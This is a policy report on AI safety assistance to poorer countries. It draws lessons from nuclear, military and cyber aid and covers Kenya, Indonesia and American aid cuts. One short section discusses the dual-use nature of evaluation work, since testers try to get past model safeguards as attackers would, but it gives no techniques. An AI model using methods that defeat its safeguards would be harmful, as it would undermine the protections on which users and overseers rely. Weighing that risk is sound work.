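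The approach is also difficult to scale. Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge that many local successes never spread, and that even Bangladesh's famous Grameen Bank has not transformed the country's financial system. Their paper proposes the approach as a subject for research and does not test it against ordinary reform. On present evidence, starting from a local problem is a sensible way to avoid creating useless institutions, but there is little reason to expect it to overcome resistance from a government that benefits from the problem.

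### A worked case: a new AI safety institute

Suppose a lower-middle-income country passes a law creating an AI safety institute. The institute has a director, a website and a seat at international meetings, and a foreign donor has trained 12 of its staff and supplied testing software. It could have all of this without anyone in the country ever finding a fault in an AI system. The table lists functions that would show the institute exists in more than name, along with evidence that could mislead.

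| Function | Good evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Staff designed a test for a harm reported in the country, such as wrong advice from a benefits chatbot | Staff ran a foreign benchmark and published the score |
| Getting access | A ministry or company that did not want a test had to allow one | The law gives the institute a right of access that it has never used |
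| Finding faults | Staff found a serious fault that the supplier had missed | Staff passed the exam at the end of a course |
| Publishing findings | The institute published a result that embarrassed its own government or the giver's companies | The institute published a set of principles |
| Changing decisions | An agency delayed, altered or cancelled a system because of a finding | Officials attended a briefing |
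| Checking the repair | Staff repeated the test and confirmed that the fault had gone | The supplier promised to fix it |

The fifth row is the most important. It is also the hardest to prove, because the agency may have planned the change anyway. The institute could ask agencies to record their plans before they see its findings. Some findings will have to stay secret for a while, such as those that would help an attacker. An independent auditor or a parliamentary committee could check that the institute had made these findings and that someone had acted on them.

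The third row is the easiest to measure. The giver could prepare AI systems with 20 hidden faults and ask staff to find them before and after the training, using different but equally difficult faults each time. If trained staff found 6 at first and 13 later, while similar officials still waiting for the course improved from 6 to 8, the training would account for about (13 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 5 extra faults. With only twelve people, the estimate would be imprecise, but it would still be more informative than an attendance list. If the improvement were large and no agency ever changed a decision, the problem would lie outside the institute, and a second course would not solve it.

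Demanding all six functions in the first year would be a mistake. If the law also requires the institute to approve every high-risk system in the country, its 12 testers will soon be approving systems without properly testing them, which is an example of premature load bearing. The testers would do better to start with one system that a willing ministry already worries about. A willing ministry is an easy case, though, so within a few years the institute should test a system at an unwilling one. Otherwise it will never find out whether its right of access works when a ministry resists.

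The donor could help by paying for completed tests and repairs instead of courses and launches. It should not pay more for finding more faults, because that would give staff a reason to report trivial ones. It also should not insist on a law first. Kenya's team was writing fraud tests for the Network before its government had settled the institute's status. A team that has already produced a few useful findings may have a better chance of getting a law with real powers than a new office that can only point to a foreign model.

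## Historical comparisons: nuclear, military and cybersecurity assistance

A new AI safety institute may achieve nothing if its government ignores it. It may also do harm, since people who learn how a model could help an attacker might use that knowledge themselves. Donors faced both problems when they shared nuclear technology, trained foreign armies and taught foreign police to investigate cybercrime.

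### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share civil nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) describes the agency's purpose as improving security by giving countries less reason to seek nuclear weapons. The agency runs safeguards, which check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons, and a technical cooperation programme, which provides training, experts and equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the bargain explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

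Much of the agency's help has little to do with reactors. For example, it supports radiotherapy for cancer patients, and in the 1990s it helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly by releasing sterilised males. Governments also made their own deals for research reactors, fuel and training.

*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies favoured other democracies. The study found very little support for the rival explanation that suppliers chose partners according to nonproliferation norms. The agreements don't show how much help followed, but the pattern is what one would expect of governments seeking influence.

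The IAEA's own technical cooperation programme also appears to be political. Countries that disagree with the United States have been more likely to receive assistance, and have received more of it, while sitting on the agency's governing board or after making a large concession on nuclear weapons. The extra assistance for board members resembles the aid that temporary members of the UN Security Council receive. Rewarding concessions is easier to defend because that use of influence served the agency's purpose.

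### Did the help spread the bomb?

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied technical cooperation through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was the most widely available source of nuclear help but had been left out of earlier research. They found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if the IAEA had helped them with the fuel cycle, which runs from preparing uranium to handling used fuel. This finding does not count against other kinds of nuclear assistance, such as radiotherapy or fly control. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a government already considering a bomb would have good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help.

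In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann argues that even training nuclear scientists raises the risk of proliferation, and that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". In the best-known example, Canada gave India a research reactor as aid in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974.

Researchers disputed Fuhrmann's claim from the start. Matthew Kroenig was one of four who replied to him in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*. In separate work, Kroenig had traced the danger to a much narrower class of "sensitive" help, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Hymans (2011) argues almost the opposite of Fuhrmann, that civil cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build a weapon.

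*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) tests the reply in the most detail. Miller counted power reactors instead of agreements, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power without starting to build a reactor. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, compared with 0.25 per cent for the rest. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher rate, at 0.51 per cent compared with 0.20 per cent. But the higher rate reflects only about four weapons programmes in 780 yearly observations, and one of them is Iran's, which began while work on its reactor was suspended.

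After Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity, countries with reactors had 40 per cent higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity alone multiplied the odds by about seven. Reactors also made little difference to whether countries already trying to build a bomb succeeded. Four of the nine with an energy programme did, as did three of the eight without one. With so few cases, a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected, as Miller partly concedes.

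Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. Many of Fuhrmann's agreements covered research and training, which spread knowledge but leave the recipient fairly independent. A power station ties the recipient to its suppliers, and Miller thinks these ties explain why nuclear power programmes are only weakly linked to weapons. Foreign contractors and inspectors make a secret weapons programme easier to discover, and dependence on suppliers makes the recipient more vulnerable to sanctions. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries were running power reactors but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type, so a government that broke the rules risked losing its fuel.

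A 1974 US government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the things that could help Washington maintain influence over foreign nuclear programmes. In 1978 the United States refused to export nuclear technology to any country that did not accept safeguards at all its facilities, including those that other suppliers had built. This dependence probably made everyone safer, although depending on a provider usually disadvantages the recipient.

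AI offers fewer such controls. A reactor is large and needs fresh fuel, whereas a government that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it secretly and without further supplies. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear fuel, though a chip keeps working after its supplier stops selling. There is also no international agency with the right to inspect AI systems. A donor that shares knowledge about dangerous models would therefore see results closer to those of Fuhrmann's research agreements than to those of Miller's power stations.

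### Paying to destroy Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus would have made them the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers. The US Congress responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn–Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. The United States paid to destroy or guard weapons that somebody might otherwise have stolen, sold or fired. The recipients got money and equipment for disarmament work they could hardly afford on their own.

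Few aid programmes can report their results this plainly. The table comes from the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), kept by DTRA, the Pentagon agency in charge, and reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

| | Held around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82% |
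| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 72% |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 | 55% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100% |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | 83% |

A destroyed submarine is better evidence that assistance worked than a course certificate, and it is the kind of visible, lasting step that Bourguignon and Gunning want donors to pay for. The numbers are not proof that American money caused all of the cuts, since Russia had treaty obligations to make many of them and might have done so later at its own expense. Deactivated warheads were also not necessarily destroyed. The case that American money made a difference is strongest for Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which were free of nuclear weapons by the end of 1996.

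Ukraine's experience also shows the danger of judging a bargain only by its results for the giver. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014. Removing the warheads reduced the danger that worried Washington, but many Ukrainians now think their country got a bad deal.

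The programme's work with scientists was harder to assess. Thousands of Soviet weapons scientists had lost their pay, and donors feared that some would go to work for countries such as Iran. In 1992 the United States, Russia and others set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to fund civilian research for them. Parrish and Robinson (2000) point out that knowledge could also spread without scientists emigrating, because foreigners could come to Russia to learn. In July 1998, for example, the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

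The centre's grants may also have had a military benefit for Russia. A critic quoted by the Lincoln Daily News (2011) thought the grants had probably undone any good they did by supporting institutes that also worked on weapons. Adriaan van der Meer, who ran the centre, replied that it had created a civilian research community almost from scratch in a country where 85 per cent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories. Both could be true of the same institute, and the dispute was never clearly settled because nobody can count how many weapons the grants kept scientists from building.

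American and Russian interests later diverged. Work to secure nuclear material had gone well while scientists from both countries planned it together, but it slowed in the late 1990s as officials on both sides took more control. By about 2011 Russia was preparing to leave the Moscow centre. *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, from WMD Junction, links this to the declining political influence of Russian scientists. In 2013 Russia also let its main threat-reduction agreement with the United States expire.

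Unlike nuclear disarmament assistance, AI safety assistance has no stockpile to reduce. A tester who finds a fault in one model has to start again when the next version comes out, and destroying one copy of a dangerous model is useless if others exist. Many of the AI models that worry recipients also come from companies in the donor countries, whereas the Soviet weapons belonged to the recipients.

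### Training other countries' armies

Security force assistance, the Pentagon's term for training, advising and equipping foreign forces, lacks the shared aim that made Nunn–Lugar work. Military Strategy Magazine puts spending on it since 2000 at more than $600 billion. The United States usually aims to deal with a threat more cheaply than by sending its own troops, and the recipient gets weapons, money and skills.

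*Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (Biddle, Macdonald and Baker, 2018) concludes that such military assistance can normally achieve modest results at most, and only when American policy is "intrusive and conditional". *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (Biddle, 2017) explains why, using principal-agent theory from economics. A principal hires an agent to do a job, as a homeowner hires a carpenter, but the two want different things, and the agent knows more than the principal about how hard the agent is working. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what the principal gets.

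In military aid this gap tends to be wide. The governments that need help are often weak and corrupt, and their leaders may fear a coup more than any foreign enemy. Such leaders do not want a skilled and independent army, so they promote loyal officers over competent ones, split up the chain of command and hand out training places as rewards.

*Training Wreck* (The American Interest, 2017) describes an Afghan pilot who graduated from an American course in 2012 as one of the best trained in his air force. Back home, he went unpaid for months, seldom flew, and made mistakes on purpose to avoid embarrassing his superiors. Although the training had worked, his air force had no use for what he had learned.

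Iraq is Biddle's main example of failure. The United States spent over $25 billion on Iraq's security forces between 2003 and 2011 and sent tens of thousands of people to train and advise them. Iraq's prime ministers saw professional officers as a threat to their position and replaced them with loyalists, and they did so faster once American troops began to leave. In June 2014 the army collapsed in Mosul against a much smaller Islamic State force.

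El Salvador is often cited as the success story because fewer than 200 American advisers and $5 billion in aid helped its government survive a guerrilla war. Biddle accepts that the government might have fallen without this help, but notes that the ruling families resisted any reform that threatened their wealth. The aid produced a long stalemate, which ended in a negotiated settlement after the Cold War.

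South Korea did much better. After the North invaded in 1950, its president, Syngman Rhee, feared conquest more than he feared his own generals, so he and the Americans now wanted the same thing. The United States sent almost 3,000 advisers, took command of the South Korean army, supervised its budgets and controlled promotions. It also threatened to withdraw support from units that performed badly. By January 1953 South Korean units held 59 per cent of the front line and met 87 per cent of the enemy's probes and attacks.

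Biddle's argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is limited. These cases only illustrate the theory, and Korea differed from Iraq in many other ways, including three years of conventional war in which soldiers learned by fighting. In Biddle's data, more corrupt countries tended to receive more American military aid, but the correlation was only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match, and chance could plausibly explain it.

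A donor that wants reform must threaten to stop assistance if the recipient does nothing, and promise to stand by a recipient that takes the risk of reforming. Biddle points out that each undermines the other. A firm promise makes the threat hard to believe, while a serious threat makes the recipient doubt that the donor will stay when reform causes trouble. A second donor makes the problem worse, as in Iraq, which could respond to American conditions by turning to Iran and to Iranian conditions by turning to the United States.

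Agency loss should be smaller in AI assistance than in military assistance, because few ministers will fear a coup by AI testers. Some agency loss is still likely wherever honest testing could embarrass the government. For example, a ministry that relies on a faulty welfare algorithm has a reason to accept donated laptops but deny testers access to the algorithm.

Korea's remedy is not available for AI, because no government would let a foreign power choose the staff of its AI institute, and few people would consider it legitimate if one did. Biddle's other suggestion applies better to AI. Governments in the Philippines and South Vietnam tolerated professional special forces because the units were too small to threaten the balance of power. A nervous government may also accept a small technical team, though a team that small may be unable to stop a powerful ministry.

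*Limited Wars in the Periphery* warns that reducing military assistance can undo what that assistance achieved and give China and Russia an opening. Providers of AI safety assistance will hear the same argument whenever they consider ending a programme that does not work.

### Cybersecurity: laws came faster than skills

Cybersecurity is the closest of these fields to AI safety, and some of the same officials handle both. Donors have helped poorer countries write strategies and cybercrime laws, train police and judges, and set up incident response teams, which warn of attacks and help victims recover. Donors benefit because criminals have fewer safe havens, and often because the recipient follows the donor's rules and knows its companies' products.

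The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise tries to stop donors from duplicating each other's work. The Netherlands launched it in The Hague in 2015 with more than 40 governments, companies and international organisations. The forum matches countries' requests with members' offers and keeps a public library of projects and tools, but leaves most of the funding and teaching to its members. The United States, a founder, decided in January 2026 to leave. WAICO similarly plans to match countries that need AI projects with suppliers, but the forum deals only with security and has companies as members.

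Results are easiest to see in laws. From 2013 to 2016 the European Union and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership, ran a cybercrime project with seven priority countries: Mauritius, Morocco, the Philippines, Senegal, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Tonga. By the end of 2018 all except South Africa had joined the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which requires members to outlaw offences such as hacking and helps their police exchange evidence. Some had asked to join before the project started, and Mauritius did so just as it began, so the results can't be credited entirely to the project.

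The treaty is also a clear case of influence through standards. Russia spent years promoting a rival UN convention, and each country that joined the treaty made the European model harder to displace. But members got help from foreign police in return, a more concrete benefit than a ranking on an index.

Governments can also use cybercrime laws against their critics. In 2020 a Philippine court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of "cyber libel" under a 2012 law. The law predates the European project, so the project didn't cause the prosecution. But the case still shows the risk of training police and prosecutors to enforce such laws, because they can use the same methods to collect evidence from a reporter's phone as from a fraudster's.

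Evaluations have tended to find much less certain gains in skills. Trained staff often leave for better-paid jobs in private companies. Evaluators have also rarely had a comparison group or measured whether officials contained attacks faster after training. Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre has developed a common scale that grades countries from "start-up" to "dynamic" on matters such as policy, education and law. Governments have used it in more than 80 countries to find gaps, but, as with the Global Index on Responsible AI, a better grade does not prove that anyone is safer.

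Before 2022, Costa Rica had much of what donors recommend. It set up a response team in 2012, and in 2017 it adopted a national strategy and joined the Budapest Convention. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into its finance ministry and other public bodies, disrupting tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. A second group attacked the health service weeks later. The damage might have been worse without the team, so the case does not prove that the help was useless. But it does show that having a strategy, a treaty and a response team is weak evidence that a country can withstand an attack. In 2023 the United States promised $25 million for Costa Rica's cyber defences, at a time when the government had strong reason to use the money well.

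### What separated success from failure

Shared aims seem to have mattered more than money. Nunn–Lugar and the Korean mission both worked when the recipient's leaders wanted roughly what Washington wanted, and the far larger effort in Iraq failed when Iraqi leaders did not. This agreement often followed a shock, such as an invasion or the collapse of a state. An AI programme can't wait for a disaster, so it is more important to start with a problem that local officials already recognise.

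Countable results helped Nunn–Lugar because they measured the danger directly. Cyber programmes could count laws and response teams, which are only means of reducing danger. The number of faults found and repaired in AI systems falls between these two kinds of measure. Each repair reduces risk, but no one knows how many faults remain, whereas the Pentagon knew roughly how many missiles were left.

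The possibility of misuse affected how much control the giver needed to keep, but it did not decide whether a programme succeeded. The United States could pay to have missiles destroyed and then leave, because a destroyed missile cannot hurt anyone. Fuel-cycle technology needed inspectors for as long as the recipient had it, and police powers need courts that will restrain the police.

### Could testing skills be turned to harm?

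Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is dual-use to some extent. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, a tester tries to get the best performance out of it and get past its safeguards, as an attacker would. Closed models limit the danger because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off accounts. The developer can't do this with an open-weight model, so an attacker needs only the same skills as the tester.

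Most AI testing skills can still be taught with little risk. In the nuclear case, the evidence of harm is stronger for help with enrichment and plutonium than for nuclear help in general, and a similar distinction applies to AI testing. Knowing how to choose good questions, check translations and calculate margins of error is of little use to a criminal. Kenya's fraud tasks also carried little risk, since fraudsters already know how to write phishing emails. The sensitive part is small and consists mainly of methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, detailed tests for the most dangerous abilities, and results from models that are not yet public.

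A course should be judged by how much it adds to what its students could find out anyway. Many testing techniques are already public, and attackers learn from each other without help from any government. A steady job in a testing institute may also keep skilled people in legitimate work, which was the hope behind the science centre in Moscow, but in both cases the effect is very hard to prove.

A giver could teach the general skills openly and restrict the sensitive material to vetted people. But a recipient who sees only the conclusions has to trust the giver, and a government that can't check a warning about a rival's model may be serving the giver's commercial interests. The giver could reduce this problem by letting a few of the recipient's vetted staff run the sensitive tests on the giver's premises. They could confirm the result for their government without taking the methods home.

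## Recipient countries observed: choice, dependence and donor withdrawal

A government that relies on a donor for warnings about AI models stops receiving them if the donor withdraws. Kenya and Indonesia have both accepted offers from rival powers, and in 2025 the United States abandoned many of its programmes abroad. These cases provide limited evidence of how dependent recipients have become.

### What a recipient would lose

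A team that tests AI needs money for salaries, computing power, access to models, test sets, and staff who know how to use them. A foreign donor may supply any of these. If it withdraws, the salaries it funds stop within a month, and a company can end access to a closed model in minutes. The team keeps any test sets it has downloaded, though these lose value as models improve or developers train on the published questions, and skilled staff stay as long as someone pays them.

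For each item, a rough measure of the loss is

loss = *s* × *v* × *t*

where *s* is the share that one giver supplies, *v* is what the whole item is worth per year, and *t* is the number of years it takes to replace the giver's share. Suppose a laboratory spends £500,000 a year on salaries and one giver pays 80 per cent of that. If another funder takes nine months to step in, the loss is 0.8 × £500,000 × 0.75 = £300,000. Suppose the same giver supplies all the computing power, worth £100,000 a year, but a commercial provider could replace it within a month. That loss is only about £8,000.

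Adding up such losses understates the danger. Testers can do little without computers, so a laboratory that goes a month without computing power also loses a month of its staff's work. Staff who go unpaid for nine months will find other jobs, and if it takes two years to train their successors, the laboratory cannot operate for nearly three years.

Dependence is not always a reason to refuse help. A country that had no testers before the donor arrived and has none after the donor leaves is worse off only if it relied on the help in the meantime, for example by letting hospitals use AI systems that the testers were supposed to check.

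### Kenya's many partners

Kenya, the only African member of the testing network, has accepted help from most of the governments that offer it. The clearest result is its national AI strategy. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) acknowledges Germany's development ministry (BMZ), the European Union, Canada's IDRC and Britain's FCDO. Germany and the EU helped fund its development, according to BMZ's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. An international body, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, led the town halls and interviews. FCDO counts the strategy among the six that AI4D researchers helped to draft, but several others could also claim credit.

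Kenya's AI strategy had so many contributors that it's impossible to identify any one donor's influence from the text. The International Science Council (2026) notes that Kenya draws on the AI policies of both the European Union and the United States, which differ a good deal. The strategy mainly aims to make Kenya Africa's leading centre for building AI models, and none of its funders had an obvious need for that.

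Other partners have offered more practical help:

- **Italy:** The Italian Embassy in Nairobi (2026) reports that an AI forum in the city distributed 1.5 million hours of computing on AI chips, enough to keep about 170 chips busy for a year, along with credits from Amazon and Microsoft.
- **Germany:** Onyeagoro (2026) describes early talks about a centre for applied AI.
- **Britain:** The government funded a study of Kenya's data for AI by Udwadia (2026) of the GSMA, an association of mobile phone companies.
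- **China:** Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, mentions Chinese plans for AI in Kenyan farming.

Kenya also has its own AI centre at JKUAT, a public university that joined a UN-backed network of such centres in July 2026. Most of this help is for building and using AI rather than testing it.

Kenya has little money of its own for its AI strategy. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) puts the cost at about 152 billion shillings (a little over $1 billion) over five years and finds no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget. Foreign partners may therefore decide which parts happen first by choosing what to fund, even if they attach no conditions.

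Kenya's attempts at legislation have been more domestic. In 2026 Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored a bill to create an AI commissioner who could register and audit AI systems. In June the Cabinet set up a committee to steer AI policy, as CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes. In July the technology ministry published the draft policy that would establish Kenya's AI safety institute.

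Kenya's Senate technology committee then rejected the AI bill. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the committee thought the heavy fines, criminal penalties and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. The committee also wants any AI law to wait for a national policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026). Kenya will therefore continue without a dedicated AI law, with only limited protection from data protection law.

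No public evidence connects the committee's decision to a foreign partner. American companies might well have disliked a commissioner with the power to audit their systems, but senators worried about Kenyan start-ups had enough reason to reject the bill. The cause can't be identified from the timing either, because several governments were helping Kenya throughout.

### The data centre that Kenya did not get

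During a state visit to Washington in May 2024, President William Ruto announced that Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, would build a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. It would run on geothermal power and provide cloud services to governments and businesses. By May 2026, its original opening date, construction had not begun.

President Ruto blames a shortage of electricity. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) quotes him saying that Kenya would have had to "shut off power for half the country" to run the data centre. By his figures, it needed about a third of Kenya's 3,000 megawatts of capacity. Ruto was trying to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure before an election in 2027, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

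The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, suggests that the project stalled over money. Microsoft wanted the government to guarantee that public bodies would buy a set amount of computing capacity every year, and the government would not commit to as much as Microsoft asked. This fits with officials telling Semafor that Kenya's Treasury had refused to approve the technology ministry's funding request. Electricity may also have been a real obstacle. The ministry insists that the project has not failed, and the companies could still return with a smaller one.

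The guarantee would have made Kenya more dependent, since public bodies would have had to keep paying Microsoft even if a cheaper supplier appeared. Kenya did not agree to it, and so kept its freedom to choose but did not get the computing power. IFP, which supports American AI exports, takes the project as evidence that a data centre's size should match real demand.

Smaller alternatives are becoming available. Nxtra, part of the Indian-controlled Airtel group, began building a 44-megawatt data centre near Nairobi in 2025. In September, allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026) reported the launch of another, run by the American company Digital Realty. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reports that Oracle, also American, is getting closer to opening a cloud service in the city. Nxtra's centre would have less than a twentieth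 of the capacity that Ruto attributed to the Microsoft project, but a small testing team needs only a few racks of AI chips.

Companies, like governments, can withdraw. In October 2026 Microsoft told employees in Nairobi that it was closing the engineering operations of its development centre there, according to *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026). If the engineers find other work in Kenya, their skills will remain useful to the country.

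The table applies the measure of dependence to AI testing in Kenya. The last column is a judgement based on the public record, because nobody has measured how long it would take to replace each item.

| What testers need | Where Kenya gets it | If the main supplier left |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Foreign grants pay for some of the research; the national AI strategy has no dedicated budget | Serious loss unless the government or another donor paid |
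| Computing power | Singapore ran the Network's tests; Italy has donated some; companies in Nairobi sell it | Replaceable within months, given the money |
| Model access | Open-weight models; closed models from American companies | Open models would remain; closed ones could go at once |
| Test sets | Public sets from the Network | Would remain but become outdated |
| Skilled staff | A small testing team and university researchers | Would remain if someone paid them |

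Kenya's weak point seems to be a lack of money to pay skilled people rather than a lack of technology. More free courses or cloud credits would do little to fix that.

### Indonesia between two groups

Indonesia has run into a different problem, because one of its partners objects to the other. The coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. President Prabowo Subianto had ordered this at a cabinet meeting three days earlier, according to ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency. Airlangga said that Indonesia needed a direct role in governing AI and that developing countries should share its benefits. Indonesia may also have hoped for more Chinese help with AI for farming and fisheries, since Okolo notes that it had sought such help before.

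American analysts want Indonesia as a customer. IFP calls it a "swing state" with strong incentives to keep on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, similarly told reporters, "We should be able to be part of both", as quoted in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

The United States objects to its partners in Pax Silica also joining rival AI initiatives. Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft American letter to 35 friendly countries, which included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to a report carried by TechCentral. The State Department later told reporters that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while substantively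 engaging in initiatives with a competing vision of AI.

Kazakhstan will be the first test of that threat. It joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, and in August it was the only country known to belong to both. AsiaOne still described it as a member of both in late October. Washington wants Kazakhstan's minerals, which makes the threat to expel it hard to believe. Indonesia's nickel and copper may give it similar protection.

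Indonesia could still miss out on some help. In the summer of 2026, the U.S. Department of State invited bids to run a Pax Silica AI assistance project. Its *Questions and Answers* (2026) told applicants to plan for work first in Panama and then in other Pax Silica signatories. Indonesia would have to join to qualify, and according to Washington it could not be a trusted member while active in WAICO.

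The official reason for the November chip rule, that chips might end up in China, explains the choice of countries better than punishment for joining WAICO does. The rule covers Indonesia, but also Singapore and Thailand, which were not on SESEC's list of WAICO members in August.

So far, taking offers from both sides has not obviously changed which suppliers Indonesia can use. It had Chinese and American cloud services before WAICO existed, from data centres that Alibaba opened there in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025. WAICO gives Indonesia a say in a new organisation, but there is no public evidence yet that membership has brought a project it would not otherwise have had. Indonesia's choice of alliances has probably narrowed, but WAICO may not be the reason, because a government that wants to process its own nickel might have stayed out of an American minerals group anyway.

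### What the American withdrawal reveals

Donors often leave because a programme has gone badly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their departure from the problems that caused it. The American cuts of 2025 are a fairly good test of dependence because they followed a US election, and recipients lost help for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

The table gives the position in January 2026, according to Okolo, a researcher who wants the United States to do more of this work.

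| American programme | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| USAID's digital programmes, including Responsible AI | Agency closed; many or all programmes without funding |
| Global AI Research Agenda | Not operating |
| Promoting American Approaches to ICT Policy and Regulation | Ended |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with technology companies | Unclear or not operating |
| AI Connect, run with the Atlantic Council, a think tank | No events since November 2024 |
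| Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership | Unclear after dismissals at the State Department in July 2025 |
| Digital Transformation with Africa | Uncertain |
| Science and technology programme with South-East Asian countries | Active until 2027 |
| Public investment in African data centres | Continuing |

AI Connect held its last event two months before President Trump took office, so the new administration's cuts can't explain why the program first stopped holding events.

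Investment in buildings and equipment survived the cuts better than training, research and policy advice. The American development bank put $90 million into Cassava Technologies, an African company, in December 2024, and the government still has $300 million in Cassava's data centre business. A data centre can keep earning money when a donor stops paying, but a training programme ends. The cuts therefore fell mainly on the help that Kenya seems to find hardest to fund on its own.

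By 2026 Washington was offering help again, but on different terms. Its volunteers go only to countries that buy American AI, and the new assistance project is for members of Pax Silica. The State Department has also promised up to $150 million to help Zipline, a Californian company that delivers medical supplies by drone, expand in Africa. It will pay only if African governments sign contracts worth $400 million, and Okolo doubts that heavily indebted countries can afford them. A government that lost a free USAID programme may therefore have to buy American products or align with Washington to get American help again.

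Other donors were active in the same field, but it's less clear that they replaced the lost money. Okolo lists the British, Canadian, German and Swedish aid agencies, along with foundations such as Gates and Mozilla, and says that the foundations often fill gaps where American support is absent. But Okolo doesn't match any particular grant to a programme that closed. The European Union's Africa Initiative is worth €500.5 million, compared with about $48 million that Washington had announced for AI capacity-building, but the European money pays for many kinds of research, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The small American figure suggests that few countries could have depended heavily on Washington for AI training.

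AI4D kept running after USAID left its group of partners. This is only weak evidence that the program can withstand a donor's withdrawal, because its budget comes from Britain and Canada.

FEWS NET, an American service that forecasts famines, is a better example of dependence, although it comes from outside AI. It went offline in January 2025, and the United States restored it around the middle of the year. No other donor had built a substitute. A service that depends on years of data and experienced analysts is evidently hard to replace in a few months, and the same may be true of a good AI testing laboratory.

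Nobody seems to have published a study of what happened to the people these American programmes trained. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because skilled staff could be the most lasting result of the help. Researchers could start by asking AI Connect participants where they work now, who pays them and whether they still use what they learned. If most stayed in public service, their countries kept much of the benefit. The South-East Asian programme could provide a rough comparison until it ends in 2027.

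### Does competition between givers protect recipients?

According to the theory of rival offers, a recipient with a good alternative can refuse burdensome conditions. Okolo expects more countries to follow Malaysia, which wants to work with both the United States and China to avoid depending too heavily on either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks China's need to court other countries gives these "swing countries" some power.

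The number of suppliers is also growing. Dhanani (2026) writes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are giving countries new choices as they expand their technology offerings. Joshi (2026) concludes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, from the cases of India and the United Arab Emirates, that most nations cannot achieve complete AI sovereignty but need not depend on the United States or China.

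Kenya offers some support for this view. It did not accept Microsoft's terms, and other companies are still building data centres there. But a tight budget would have been a reason to refuse even if no other company had been interested.

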